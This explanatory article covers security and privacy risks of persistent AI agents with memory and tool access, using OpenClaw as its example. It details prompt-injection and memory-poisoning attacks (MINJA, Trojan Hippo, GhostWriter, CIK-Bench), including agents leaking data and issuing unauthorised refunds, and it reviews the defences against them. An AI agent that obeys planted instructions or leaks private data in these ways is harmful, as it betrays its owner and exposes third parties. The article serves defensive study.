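# Security and privacy of persistent AI agents that hold memory, computer access and social-media accounts

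## What a persistent agent holds and who can misuse it

A persistent AI agent is a language-model system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and keeps state from earlier sessions that affects its later behaviour. People assign such agents to answer email, maintain a code repository or run a social-media account, and leave them working for weeks. The work requires credentials, meaning passwords, keys, tokens or logged-in sessions that let their holder act on a system. These credentials and the rights of the computer account under which the agent runs determine its authority, meaning the set of actions it can carry out. An attacker who steers the agent can use that authority, and the agent also acts with it when it makes a mistake.

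*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual agent design episodic. The agent receives a task, calls tools, returns an answer and resets. The reset clears its context window, the text the model can see at one moment, and with it whatever the agent learned during the task. This makes safety fairly easy to reason about. If the current prompt contains nothing hostile, and the owner (the person entitled to direct the agent and change its access) has authorised the current tool calls, nothing from an earlier task can interfere.

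A persistent agent also has memory, which is anything it stores outside the context window and reads again later, including notes, logs and its own instruction files. Suppose that in March an agent saves a note that a project's mailing list reaches only the five team members. In May two outsiders join the list. In June the owner asks the agent to send the raw interview data to the team. The request is harmless, and the agent has permission to send mail. But the agent relies on its note and emails the list, so the two outsiders also receive the data. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the June request, because the error was in the March note, which was out of date.

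Ding and colleagues list other failures of this kind. A stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. An agent can repeat a procedure that worked once in a situation it no longer fits, or trust a months-old summary over fresh evidence because its search ranks the summary higher. How long the agent runs doesn't matter here, so a coding assistant that works one hour a week but remembers the repository's conventions belongs to the same class as one that never stops. In the 435 works they classified, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up, though they present the collection as an overview of the field, not a complete count.

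### OpenClaw as a worked example

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services and to the computer it runs on. It appeared in November 2025 and has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program had more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its popularity and detailed public documentation make it convenient to study, although its developers changed several parts of it during 2026.

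The owner chooses the model, such as one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The model only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model as text. The gateway is a process between the model and the outside world. It holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and similar channels, routes each message to a session and checks who sent it. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the local machine, and on most channels it replies to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. Container images, which package the program for servers, accept connections from beyond the local machine by default.

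OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions and memory in a folder of plain text files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md a persona and its limits, IDENTITY.md the agent's name and style, USER.md a profile of the owner, TOOLS.md notes on local tools, and MEMORY.md a curated long-term memory. A subfolder holds daily notes. For every run, OpenClaw builds a new system prompt, the opening block of instructions for the model. On most setups it copies the main files into that prompt, as OpenClaw's *System prompt* explains. Daily notes normally stay out of the prompt until the agent looks them up. On Codex, OpenAI's agent software, the model usually gets a pointer to MEMORY.md instead of its contents.

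The agent can rewrite nearly all of these files with its built-in writing and editing tools. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's default instruction file, *AGENTS.md*, directs the agent to record lessons in AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md and to edit MEMORY.md freely in private sessions with its owner. It does not direct the agent to edit SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md, but the agent can change them with the same tools. Text that the agent writes can therefore later become part of its instructions, in the same plain text as the owner's own. The developers did block the agent's configuration tool from changing the settings that govern approval of shell commands. However, those settings are in a file on the host computer, so the agent may be able to change them another way, depending on its file permissions.

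OpenClaw also acts when nobody has written to it. For the first half of 2026, it woke the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, another file the agent could edit. The developers called this a heartbeat. By November 2026 they had folded heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, and the program no longer read that file while running. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a standard setup creates one "Proactive check" that also runs every 30 minutes, and each job carries private notes that the agent can rewrite while the job runs. Scheduled jobs can also use connected tools. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, these tools keep only the authority captured when someone created or reauthorised the job, and OpenClaw checks that authority against current policy at each run.

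The remaining parts are the shell, which runs commands on the computer, and the browser. A browser in which the owner has logged in to a bank or social network also holds credentials for those accounts. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the host without asking for approval, which its *Security trust model* describes as intentional for a single trusted operator. Owners can instead switch on a sandbox, an environment that enforces limits on which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. OpenClaw's prompt also contains safety instructions, but its developers label these "advisory, not enforcement". The model may disregard them, but it cannot use a tool that the program withholds.

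### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the content it reads as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

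A language model receives the owner's request, the memory file and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Special markers can show where the user's turn ends and a document begins, but the model is only trained to respect them, and no separate mechanism enforces them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Developers cannot simply train away the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, because it is also what makes an assistant useful.

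Attackers can also forge the markers themselves. Some self-hosted model servers treat look-alike markers in a web page as genuine, so the page's author can fake a turn of the conversation. OpenClaw therefore strips known markers from external content. This blocks the forgery, but an attacker can still try to persuade the agent in plain words.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a crowdsourced contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The contest counted a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone could be higher. Even a 0.5% success rate matters for an agent with a public address, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt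 had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who sent 200 messages would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from failures. The same documentation cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them.

Even if only the owner can message the agent, an attacker can reach it through hostile text in the search results, attachments or incoming mail it reads.

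### Sources of harm

A persistent agent holds several things an attacker may want. Its memory records what the owner is doing and planning, and its secrets give access to other systems. The host computer and the accounts are valuable in themselves. So is the reputation attached to the accounts, because readers attribute an agent's posts to the person whose name is on them. Mailboxes and chat logs also contain the data of other people, who usually had no say in whether an agent should read it.

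Several of the entry points below have already appeared in practice or in demonstrations. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, includes a small example of harm without an attacker. The table uses "non-owner" for anyone who can reach the agent but has no right to direct it.

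| Source of harm | Entry point | Assets most exposed | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who can send a message | Chat channel, mailbox | Memory, secrets, accounts | The agent does what a non-owner asks, with the owner's authority |
| The author of a web page | Page text, search results, links | Host, memory, accounts | Hidden text led an agent to run a script that planted lasting instructions (MITRE) |
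| A malicious extension | A downloaded add-on, called a "skill" in OpenClaw | Host, secrets | A hidden prompt in a published skill ran code on the user's machine (MITRE) |
| A thief with access to the disk | Stolen laptop, copied backup | Memory, secrets, other people's data | The thief reads saved conversations and credential files without contacting the model |
| Another agent | Direct messages, shared files or sessions | Memory, other people's data | One agent reads another's conversations or passes on a hostile instruction |
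| A careless owner | Configuration | Everything the agent can reach | Owners left hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet (MITRE) |
| The agent itself, with no attacker | A vague or incomplete instruction | Reputation, accounts, host | An agent kept replying to mail it had already answered (Shapira and colleagues) |

Preventing every prompt injection would help with only some of the cases in these rows. Someone who steals the disk can read session transcripts without deceiving a model, because OpenClaw stores them as files on the machine. The researcher who found the open control interfaces read credentials from a configuration file, then gained full control of the software container by asking through the chat window. In the email episode, the instruction lacked a stopping condition, and the researchers eventually limited the agent to unread messages.

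The people who built the poisoned skill did it as a demonstration, exploiting flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy. It passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so a skill can have one without being malicious.

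According to OpenClaw's threat model, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and most failures happen because someone asks and the agent complies. The developers support one trust boundary per gateway, for either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Within that boundary, any agent outside a sandbox can by default list, read and search the sessions of every other agent, including other users' transcripts. The developers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This position is coherent for a personal tool, but it leaves the owner to decide how much a deceived agent can do.

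The oldest guidance on that decision is the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the authority its current task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It therefore applies to the last row of the table as much as to the first. An owner applies the principle by setting a scope, meaning the limits on which task, data, actions and period a credential or memory record covers.

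Persistent agents make this harder because their tasks change while their access stays. An agent may need to send mail for ten minutes but keep permission to send it for a year. OpenClaw's developers recommend deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model. That advice fits the principle. Their default of letting the agent run shell commands without approval fits it less well, because even an agent that only a trusted person can message may read untrustworthy web pages.

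### The lethal trifecta

Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows the instruction can read the private data and send it out.

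An agent that handles a researcher's mail might have access to confidential interview transcripts, receive messages from strangers, and be able to send replies. A stranger could pose as a colleague and ask the agent to forward the transcripts to an outside address, then delete the originals. If the agent complies, the stranger obtains the transcripts and the researcher loses access to them.

Removing any one part stops the theft but leaves some way to damage files, accounts or reputation. If the researcher moves the transcripts to a store that the agent cannot read, the stranger cannot get them, but a similar message could still make the agent send insults to the whole address book. If the agent reads only what the researcher wrote, the stranger cannot instruct it, though it could still misunderstand the researcher and delete the wrong folder. If the agent can read mail but cannot send anything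 out, it cannot pass the transcripts to the stranger, but the hostile message can still make it delete them. Willison's claim covers only data theft.

An agent with its "send" button disabled can still leak data, because stolen text can be hidden in the address of a web page it requests, an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Someone who assembles an agent from separate mail, web and shell tools has no vendor to secure the combined system. Willison also distrusts filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid combining all three parts. An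 OpenClaw agent has all three once its owner connects a mailbox and a browser.

### Persistent memory as a fourth condition

In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed adding persistent memory to Willison's list. Its *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) argues that memory lets an attacker delay an attack. A hostile instruction would otherwise have to work in the session in which the agent reads it, but an attacker who gets text into the agent's notes can wait until the agent has the right task or tool. The attacker can also split the instruction into harmless-looking pieces that arrive separately. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for getting false facts or instructions into an agent's memory so that they affect a later session.

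Memory can bring the three parts of the trifecta together across sessions, even when no single session contains them all. It is not a required condition like the other three, because an agent with no memory can also lose data to the trifecta. Suppose a careful owner has the agent search the web on Mondays, with no access to the mailbox, and answer mail on Tuesdays, some of it confidential, with no access to the web or to messages from strangers. Neither session contains all three parts, because Monday's lacks private data and Tuesday's lacks untrusted content. But if both sessions share one memory, a web page can put a note into it on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent reads that note alongside the confidential mail, with the means to send it. The separation fails unless the owner separates the memory as well.

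Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, made this argument without running an experiment. A demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer, one of MITRE's four cases, supports the central step. A web page induced OpenClaw to run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts, and the attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. Other experiments have poisoned memory through ordinary queries, without running any script. The company's further claim, that OpenClaw stored all memory without distinguishing its sources, trust levels or expiry dates, has less support. MITRE's report says the same in nearly the same words, so the two hardly count as independent findings. As described, OpenClaw's memory lacked provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and how it was changed. Without it, an owner who finds a strange instruction in MEMORY.md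 cannot easily tell whether it came from a conversation, a web page or the agent's own summary of both.

Researchers have only begun to measure attacks that cross sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes to act. The number of papers on memory attacks that cross sessions doubled from three to six when the search was extended to April 2026. None of the surveyed benchmarks tested attacks of that duration, so an agent could pass them all without anyone having checked how it uses a note saved in an earlier session. Chu sorted the papers alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one, which matters for the count of six but less for the lack of benchmarks.

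## How an attack stored in memory acts in a later session

None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey followed a planted note from one session into another, but several experiments now have. Suppose an agent handles a researcher's email. A stranger writes that the researcher's colleague Dana has a new address, and the agent saves it. Three weeks later the researcher asks the agent to send Dana a draft, and the agent sends it to the stranger. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, use a similar changed address to explain GhostWriter, their attack on email assistants. The stranger needs to send only one message, and the researcher's own request later triggers the leak.

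### From a message to an action

The agent first has to read the attacker's message, which is easy to arrange with a mailbox because anyone can write to it. The owner could keep strangers' mail away from the agent, but that would make an email assistant much less useful. Filters for prompt injection offer limited protection because they mostly look for commands, and Dana's new address is not a command. Torres and colleagues ran their messages through two such filters. One, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of them. The other, a general-purpose model asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as polite statements of fact.

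Next, the agent must save something to memory. Some agents save a note only when the model calls a memory tool, so the attacker must induce that call. Others pass every turn to a second model that extracts facts, or save the whole transcript in pieces. In those designs, the attacker's message only has to appear in the conversation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories eagerly, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more openings. The owner can defend against this stage of the attack by having each record checked before the agent stores it.

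The false address must then survive summarising. A summary may drop it, or a length limit may separate an instruction from the condition that should trigger it. But summarising sometimes helps the attacker by turning a tentative claim into an apparent fact, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey cites an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on them less. In Dana's case, "a stranger says that Dana has moved to this address" could become "Dana's address is this one". Storing the source with the record would preserve the difference.

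A poisoned record can affect a later session only if it enters the model's context window. On most setups, OpenClaw loads it automatically by copying MEMORY.md into every prompt. Other agents retrieve only the few records most similar to the current request, so an attacker can word the message to resemble a request they expect, such as one to email a client. The poisoned record may still be left out if other records on the same subject match the request more closely, and a second check can discard suspicious records before the model sees them.

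Finally, the model has to act on the record, using a tool that can do the damage. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) explains why earlier defences often fail here. In the first session, the hostile text arrives as the output of a mail tool, which some defences treat as untrusted. In the later session, the agent's software inserts the same text into the system prompt, which developers train models to give high authority. The owner can still prevent the leak by withholding the sending tool or by confirming each new recipient.

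### How small chances add up

As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent stores the poisoned record with probability 0.5, retrieves the stored record in any given later session with probability 0.05, and obeys it once retrieved with probability 0.4. The attack's chance of succeeding in that session is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1%.

Over 100 sessions, the chance rises to about 43%, assuming the sessions are independent. Once the record is in memory, each session has a 2% chance of triggering it, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of storage gives 43%. Treating the original 1% as a fresh chance each time would give 63%, which is too high because all the sessions depend on the same write. The total cannot exceed the 50% chance of storage, however many sessions follow.

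The same arithmetic helps to compare defences. A check that makes storage ten times less likely cuts the attack's 43% chance of success to about 4%. Making the agent ten times less likely to obey cuts it only to 9%, because the attacker still gets 100 attempts. Deleting the record after 30 sessions cuts the original 43% to about 23%.

Real sessions are not independent. Das and colleagues repeated one of their tests 20 times, shuffling the order of the harmless sessions that came before the trigger. With an agent that keeps its recent conversation history, 14 of the 20 runs reached 100% success and the other six were substantially lower. If some agents retrieve a poisoned record almost every time and others almost never, the chance of at least one retrieval over 100 sessions is lower than the calculation suggests for the same average retrieval rate.

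### Attackers who only ask questions

An attacker may need no more access than any other user. Dong, Xu and colleagues (*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, 2025) studied agents that share one memory among all their users. These agents store past questions with the reasoning used to answer them, and reuse these records as examples for similar questions. The attack, MINJA, consists entirely of ordinary queries.

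In the hospital version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's records are now kept under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question several times, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples, so it keeps producing the false step with less prompting. Eventually, memory contains an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that looks up B. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent may follow that example and return B's data.

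Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital agent that used two databases, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In each setting they tried nine pairs of patients, drugs, products or terms, and mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted the false reasoning, and 76.8% of the later test queries reproduced it. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

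These agents started with an empty memory or with only four records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that a hospital system in real use would hold many correct records, which would crowd out the false ones. They repeated the hospital attack with two attack queries. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty, but 6.67% when memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. On the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, success fell from 53% to zero. When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, the success rates rose to 38% and 27%.

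That is a large effect from six records, but the test used only one pair of patients and one final question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The agent also compared records by counting differing characters, which favours a record that mentions only patient A over one that mentions both patients. Dong and colleagues' results partly support the objection. On one hospital database, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. On the other database and in the shopping task, it stayed above 80%. They suspect that questions in the first database are so short and similar that harmless records easily displace the poisoned ones.

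Existing records therefore seem to protect the agent's answer to a question when many of them are correct and resemble that question. Sunil and colleagues expect more protection in hospital systems with millions of records, which is plausible but untested. There would be less protection if the attacker chose a subject with few records in memory, such as the address of a colleague who joined last week.

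### Attackers who send an email

The attacker in Trojan Hippo Bench cannot question the agent or see its answers. They send one email, which the agent reads when its owner asks it to check the inbox. The email plants an instruction that when the owner later discusses tax, health, finance, identity documents or a legal matter, the agent should forward those details to the attacker. Security researchers had already shown attacks of this kind on ChatGPT and Gemini, but these were single demonstrations, and the vendors then patched the flaws.

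Das and colleagues automated the search for an effective email. A program proposed eight variants per round for up to 40 rounds, tried each on a simulated assistant and kept the best. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases. Each reported success rate is an average over 60 runs, and a run counted as a success only if all the personal details in the owner's message reached the attacker. The program had access to the assistant's system prompt and memory design, which an attacker might learn by studying a public product.

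After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design. Against GPT-5-mini it succeeded 15% to 85% of the time, and the rate was lowest when the model had to call a tool to save a note. The paper's abstract reports 85–100%, which covers only the attacker's best result on each model. Emails optimised for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in up to 70% of runs, but they never worked with one of the memory designs.

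These 100 harmless sessions tested whether the planted record would last. The attacker had only one chance to benefit from it, when the sensitive subject came up afterwards. Because the harmless sessions avoided sensitive subjects, memory probably contained few records to compete with the planted one. This may partly explain why a filled memory gave so little protection here and so much in the hospital experiment.

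GhostWriter covers a wider range of memory designs. Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, and tested five memory systems with four models. Each memory already held a simulated week of work. The agents stored about 98% of the poisoned messages and acted on about 60%. The researchers describe the 60% as activation after retrieval, so the share of all poisoned messages that led to harm may be somewhat lower. The 60% rate also applies only when the owner makes the kind of request the attacker prepared for.

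The lowest rate, 28%, came from a system called ExpeL running on Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL presents memories to the model as examples of past attempts, which carry less weight than facts. Polite wording worked well for misleading the agent or leaking data, but much less well for getting the agent to break an explicit rule, such as never sending mail without the owner's review.

### Attackers who can already write to memory

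In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) attacked a live OpenClaw agent with access to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. Their benchmark, CIK-Bench, has 88 cases covering 12 kinds of harm. They planted an attack in the agent's files or skills in one session, then triggered it in a new session with a request that sounded routine. In one case, a note in MEMORY.md claimed that the owner regularly refunded recent charges. When asked to do the usual refunds, the agent returned six payments worth $867.97.

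Without poisoning, the harmful requests succeeded in 24.6% of attempts, averaged over four models. The average rose to 74% when long-term memory was poisoned, 64% when the files that describe the agent and its owner were poisoned, and 68% when skills were poisoned. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

In the published demonstration, however, the planted note arrives as a request in the owner's own chat. The benchmark therefore measures how much a poisoned file changes the agent's behaviour. The email experiments and HiddenLayer's web page are better evidence of how easily a stranger could poison the file.

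*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) assumes a more powerful attacker, one who can alter the agent's memory database. It examines ElizaOS, a framework for agents that carry out cryptocurrency transactions. ElizaOS stored successful transactions and added them to the context window for later requests, so a forged history could make the attacker's request look like established practice. A defence that stopped basic prompt injection did not stop requests that fitted the forged history. ElizaOS agents also serve many users at once and draw on context from all of them, so one false memory can affect people who never dealt with the attacker. However, database access is a strong assumption. An owner who keeps intruders out of the database stops this version of the attack, but not one that enters through conversation.

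### Checking records before storage

A provenance label offers protection only when a rule uses it. Torres and colleagues tested three increasingly strict rules for admitting records, together called AM-Sentry. The loosest has a model judge only whether a record will be useful later, while the other two also take its source into account.

The middle rule can miss the attack because it gives contact information a low score even when a stranger sends it. A model scores each record from 0 to 1 for its type and its origin. The software multiplies the type score by one minus the origin score and rejects the record if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction scores 1.0 for type and a stranger's email scores 0.2 for origin, so the software rejects a stranger's instruction with a result of 0.8. Contact information scores only 0.1 for type, so Dana's false address gets 0.08, and the software stores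 it if the model also rates it useful enough to keep. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule admitted 70% to 84% of the poisoned messages.

The strictest rule has the model judge directly whether a record could redirect messages or leak information. With this rule, three of the models stored only 15% of poisoned messages on average, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. A second check at retrieval brought completed attacks below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. In the system that Torres and colleagues report in most detail, answers matched the reference answers only slightly less well, by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers did not know about these checks, and an attacker who tested messages against the rules would probably do better. The researchers also chose the weights by intuition.

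Sunil and colleagues found that a model judging trust can reject every record or accept poisoned ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their system rejected all 23 candidate records, so memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, all with perfect trust scores, and 54 of those were poisoned. Dong and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o, where a general instruction to flag risky queries caught 123 of 135 attacks on one hospital database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

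Das and colleagues used fixed rules instead of such judgements. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, followed by the agent's average success on seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Notes saved by a tool | Facts extracted by a model | Searchable transcript | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
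| Store only the owner's messages | not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Store nothing once the session has read the inbox | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit each record to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | not applicable |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. An agent that stores nothing after reading the inbox cannot later recall anything from that session, including a legitimate change of address. An agent that stores only the owner's messages forgets its own suggestions. With the searchable transcript, success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. The 80-character limit gave no protection for notes saved by a tool, because an attack can be short enough to fit.

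Locking the files is a less selective defense. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, file protection reduced the success rate of malicious writes from 87% to 5%. (The abstract gives the share blocked as 97%.) It also reduced the success rate of legitimate updates from 100% to below 13%, so the agent could hardly learn anything. An owner might accept that for an agent with a fixed routine, but probably not for a personal assistant.

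Quarantine would hold a record from an untrusted source in a separate store until the owner approves it. None of these experiments measured its effect. It could recover some of the usefulness that the fixed rules lose, because the agent would keep the new address instead of discarding it. The owner would still have to notice that an ordinary-looking address needs checking, but could then phone Dana to confirm it, which the model can't do.

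### Controlling what the agent does with a record

The last rule in the table lets the agent store untrusted text but restricts what the agent can do after reading it. The software marks a session as tainted once the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted record. For the rest of that session, the software blocks every tool that sends data out and marks everything the agent writes to memory as tainted. Das and colleagues prove that their attack cannot succeed under this rule, regardless of the model's judgement. The agent must retrieve the planted instruction to follow it, and retrieving it taints the session, so the agent can no longer send data out.

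The same rule stops the assistant from replying to an email it has just read, unless the owner steps in. The rule fails if the agent copies tainted text to a place where the software does not track the mark. It also covers only the tools on its list, so it would block a Stripe refund only if refunds were listed, and it would not stop the wrong answer about patient A, which involves no sending. The note about refunds would carry no mark if it came through the owner's own chat, as in the CIK-Bench demonstration.

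Asking the owner is less disruptive than blocking everything. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenWall, which inspects text just before it enters memory, reaches a tool or changes whom the agent acts for. A small local model makes most decisions and passes difficult cases to a larger one. TokenWall can allow the text, rewrite it, block it or ask the owner. Of the 88 CIK-Bench attacks, 12.5% still succeeded. Of 38 harmless cases, 97.4% went through without TokenWall asking the owner.

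The benchmark counts an attack as stopped when TokenWall refers it to a person, which happened in 33% of cases. If the owner approved all of them, the attack success rate would be 45.5%. A rival defence, ClawKeeper, let 14.7% of attacks succeed and referred 69.3%, so its rate could reach 84% if the owner approved all of those. These are worst cases, and TokenWall's developers ran the comparison, but a low attack success rate may still depend heavily on how carefully the owner reviews the referred cases.

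Expiry limits how long a record can act and how much private data memory can leak. Its security benefit depends on the attacker's timing. Trojan Hippo's planted records still worked after 100 sessions, so a one-year limit would do little to protect an assistant in daily use. Dong and colleagues note that their attacker can write to memory immediately before the victim's query. Later updates can also renew a planted instruction, which would restart the expiry period if the software counted from the latest change.

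Sunil and colleagues tried a gentler version, in which records lose trust as they age, and measured no gain. One model had nothing in memory to expire. The poisoned records in the other model's memory had perfect scores, and the retrieval filter would have removed none of them.

### Drift from many harmless-looking records

Checks on individual records can catch an attack only if at least one record looks wrong. Suppose a supplier wants a laboratory's agent to favour its microscopes. Over two months, the supplier sends the agent thirty emails, each with a true and mildly favourable detail, such as a quick repair or a satisfied customer. The agent saves a note of each one. When a researcher asks which microscope to buy, most of the notes the agent retrieves favour this supplier. None of the notes contains an instruction or a false claim, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also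 reject similar notes from honest sources.

Lin and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can shift as slightly biased records accumulate, long before any one of them triggers a safety check. They also cite experiments in which behaviour changed depending on which experiences were kept, or the order in which the agent combined them, even though each experience was valid. Provenance helps a little because it lets the owner see that thirty notes came from one company, but a supplier who writes from thirty addresses would be harder to spot.

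A detector can also miss attacks when it reads all the sessions together. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a detector that judges each session separately with one that gives a model the full log of incoming messages. On a harder set of attacks, in which the danger appeared only across sessions, each detector caught about half the share of attacks it had caught on an easier set.

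The full log fitted easily in the model's context window, so lack of space does not explain the loss. A third detector, which kept only the 50 most informative fragments, performed better. The test used only 54 scenarios in each set, one family of models and first-draft prompts.

Finding and removing the records responsible for a poisoning may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that distil new skills from their own past work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agents had derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

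## What an agent's memory reveals about people

A record can do harm even when it is true and no attacker planted it. Suppose the researcher's colleague Dana writes that she is starting chemotherapy and will miss Thursday meetings until June. The agent saves this without her consent so that it can plan around her absence. In April, a co-author at another university asks why a draft is late, and the agent replies that Dana is having chemotherapy.

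### How private data enters and leaves

Owners supply much of the data themselves, often while asking for help with something else. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with long-term memory in June and July 2026, using invented users with 83 personal details each. These users never asked the assistants to remember anything, but Claude kept 31% of the details and ChatGPT kept 81%.

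Mail and documents are another source. When the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", the share that Copilot kept rose from 40% to 65%. People write such phrases in ordinary emails and notes, so an assistant may store a document's contents when the user only wanted a summary.

An assistant can also infer things that nobody said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT then saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but an assistant could in the same way note that a user has an illness because they asked about a drug.

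Much of what an owner says or reads concerns other people. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) gives the example of a clinician who asks an agent how to treat a patient. The stored question reveals the patient's condition, and the patient may not know the agent exists.

The data can leave just as easily. Someone who can message the agent may ask for a detail, or send a series of queries designed to extract as many records as possible. The agent may reveal too much in an ordinary message, as it did with Dana's illness. A thief can read the session logs. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives everything in the prompt. An OpenClaw agent that copies MEMORY.md into every prompt therefore sends the provider the whole file each time. Jarin and colleagues treat the provider as a possible adversary because it could store data where users cannot see it, or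 use the data for purposes other than personalising answers.

### Contextual integrity

Calling Dana's illness private does not settle who may hear about it, because the researcher already knows and her employer may need to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed this problem in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and a 2009 book, *Privacy in Context*. In her account, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared, such as a promise of confidence or a legal duty to report.

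Here the agent is the sender, Dana is the subject, the information concerns her health, and she shared it in confidence. If the researcher asks the agent when to hold a meeting, the agent can mention the treatment, because Dana told the researcher about it herself. When the personnel office asks about her absence, the agent may tell it about the illness if Dana asked the researcher to report it, and should otherwise leave that to her. The co-author needs to know that the draft will be late, and perhaps that Dana will often be away until June, but is not entitled to know why.

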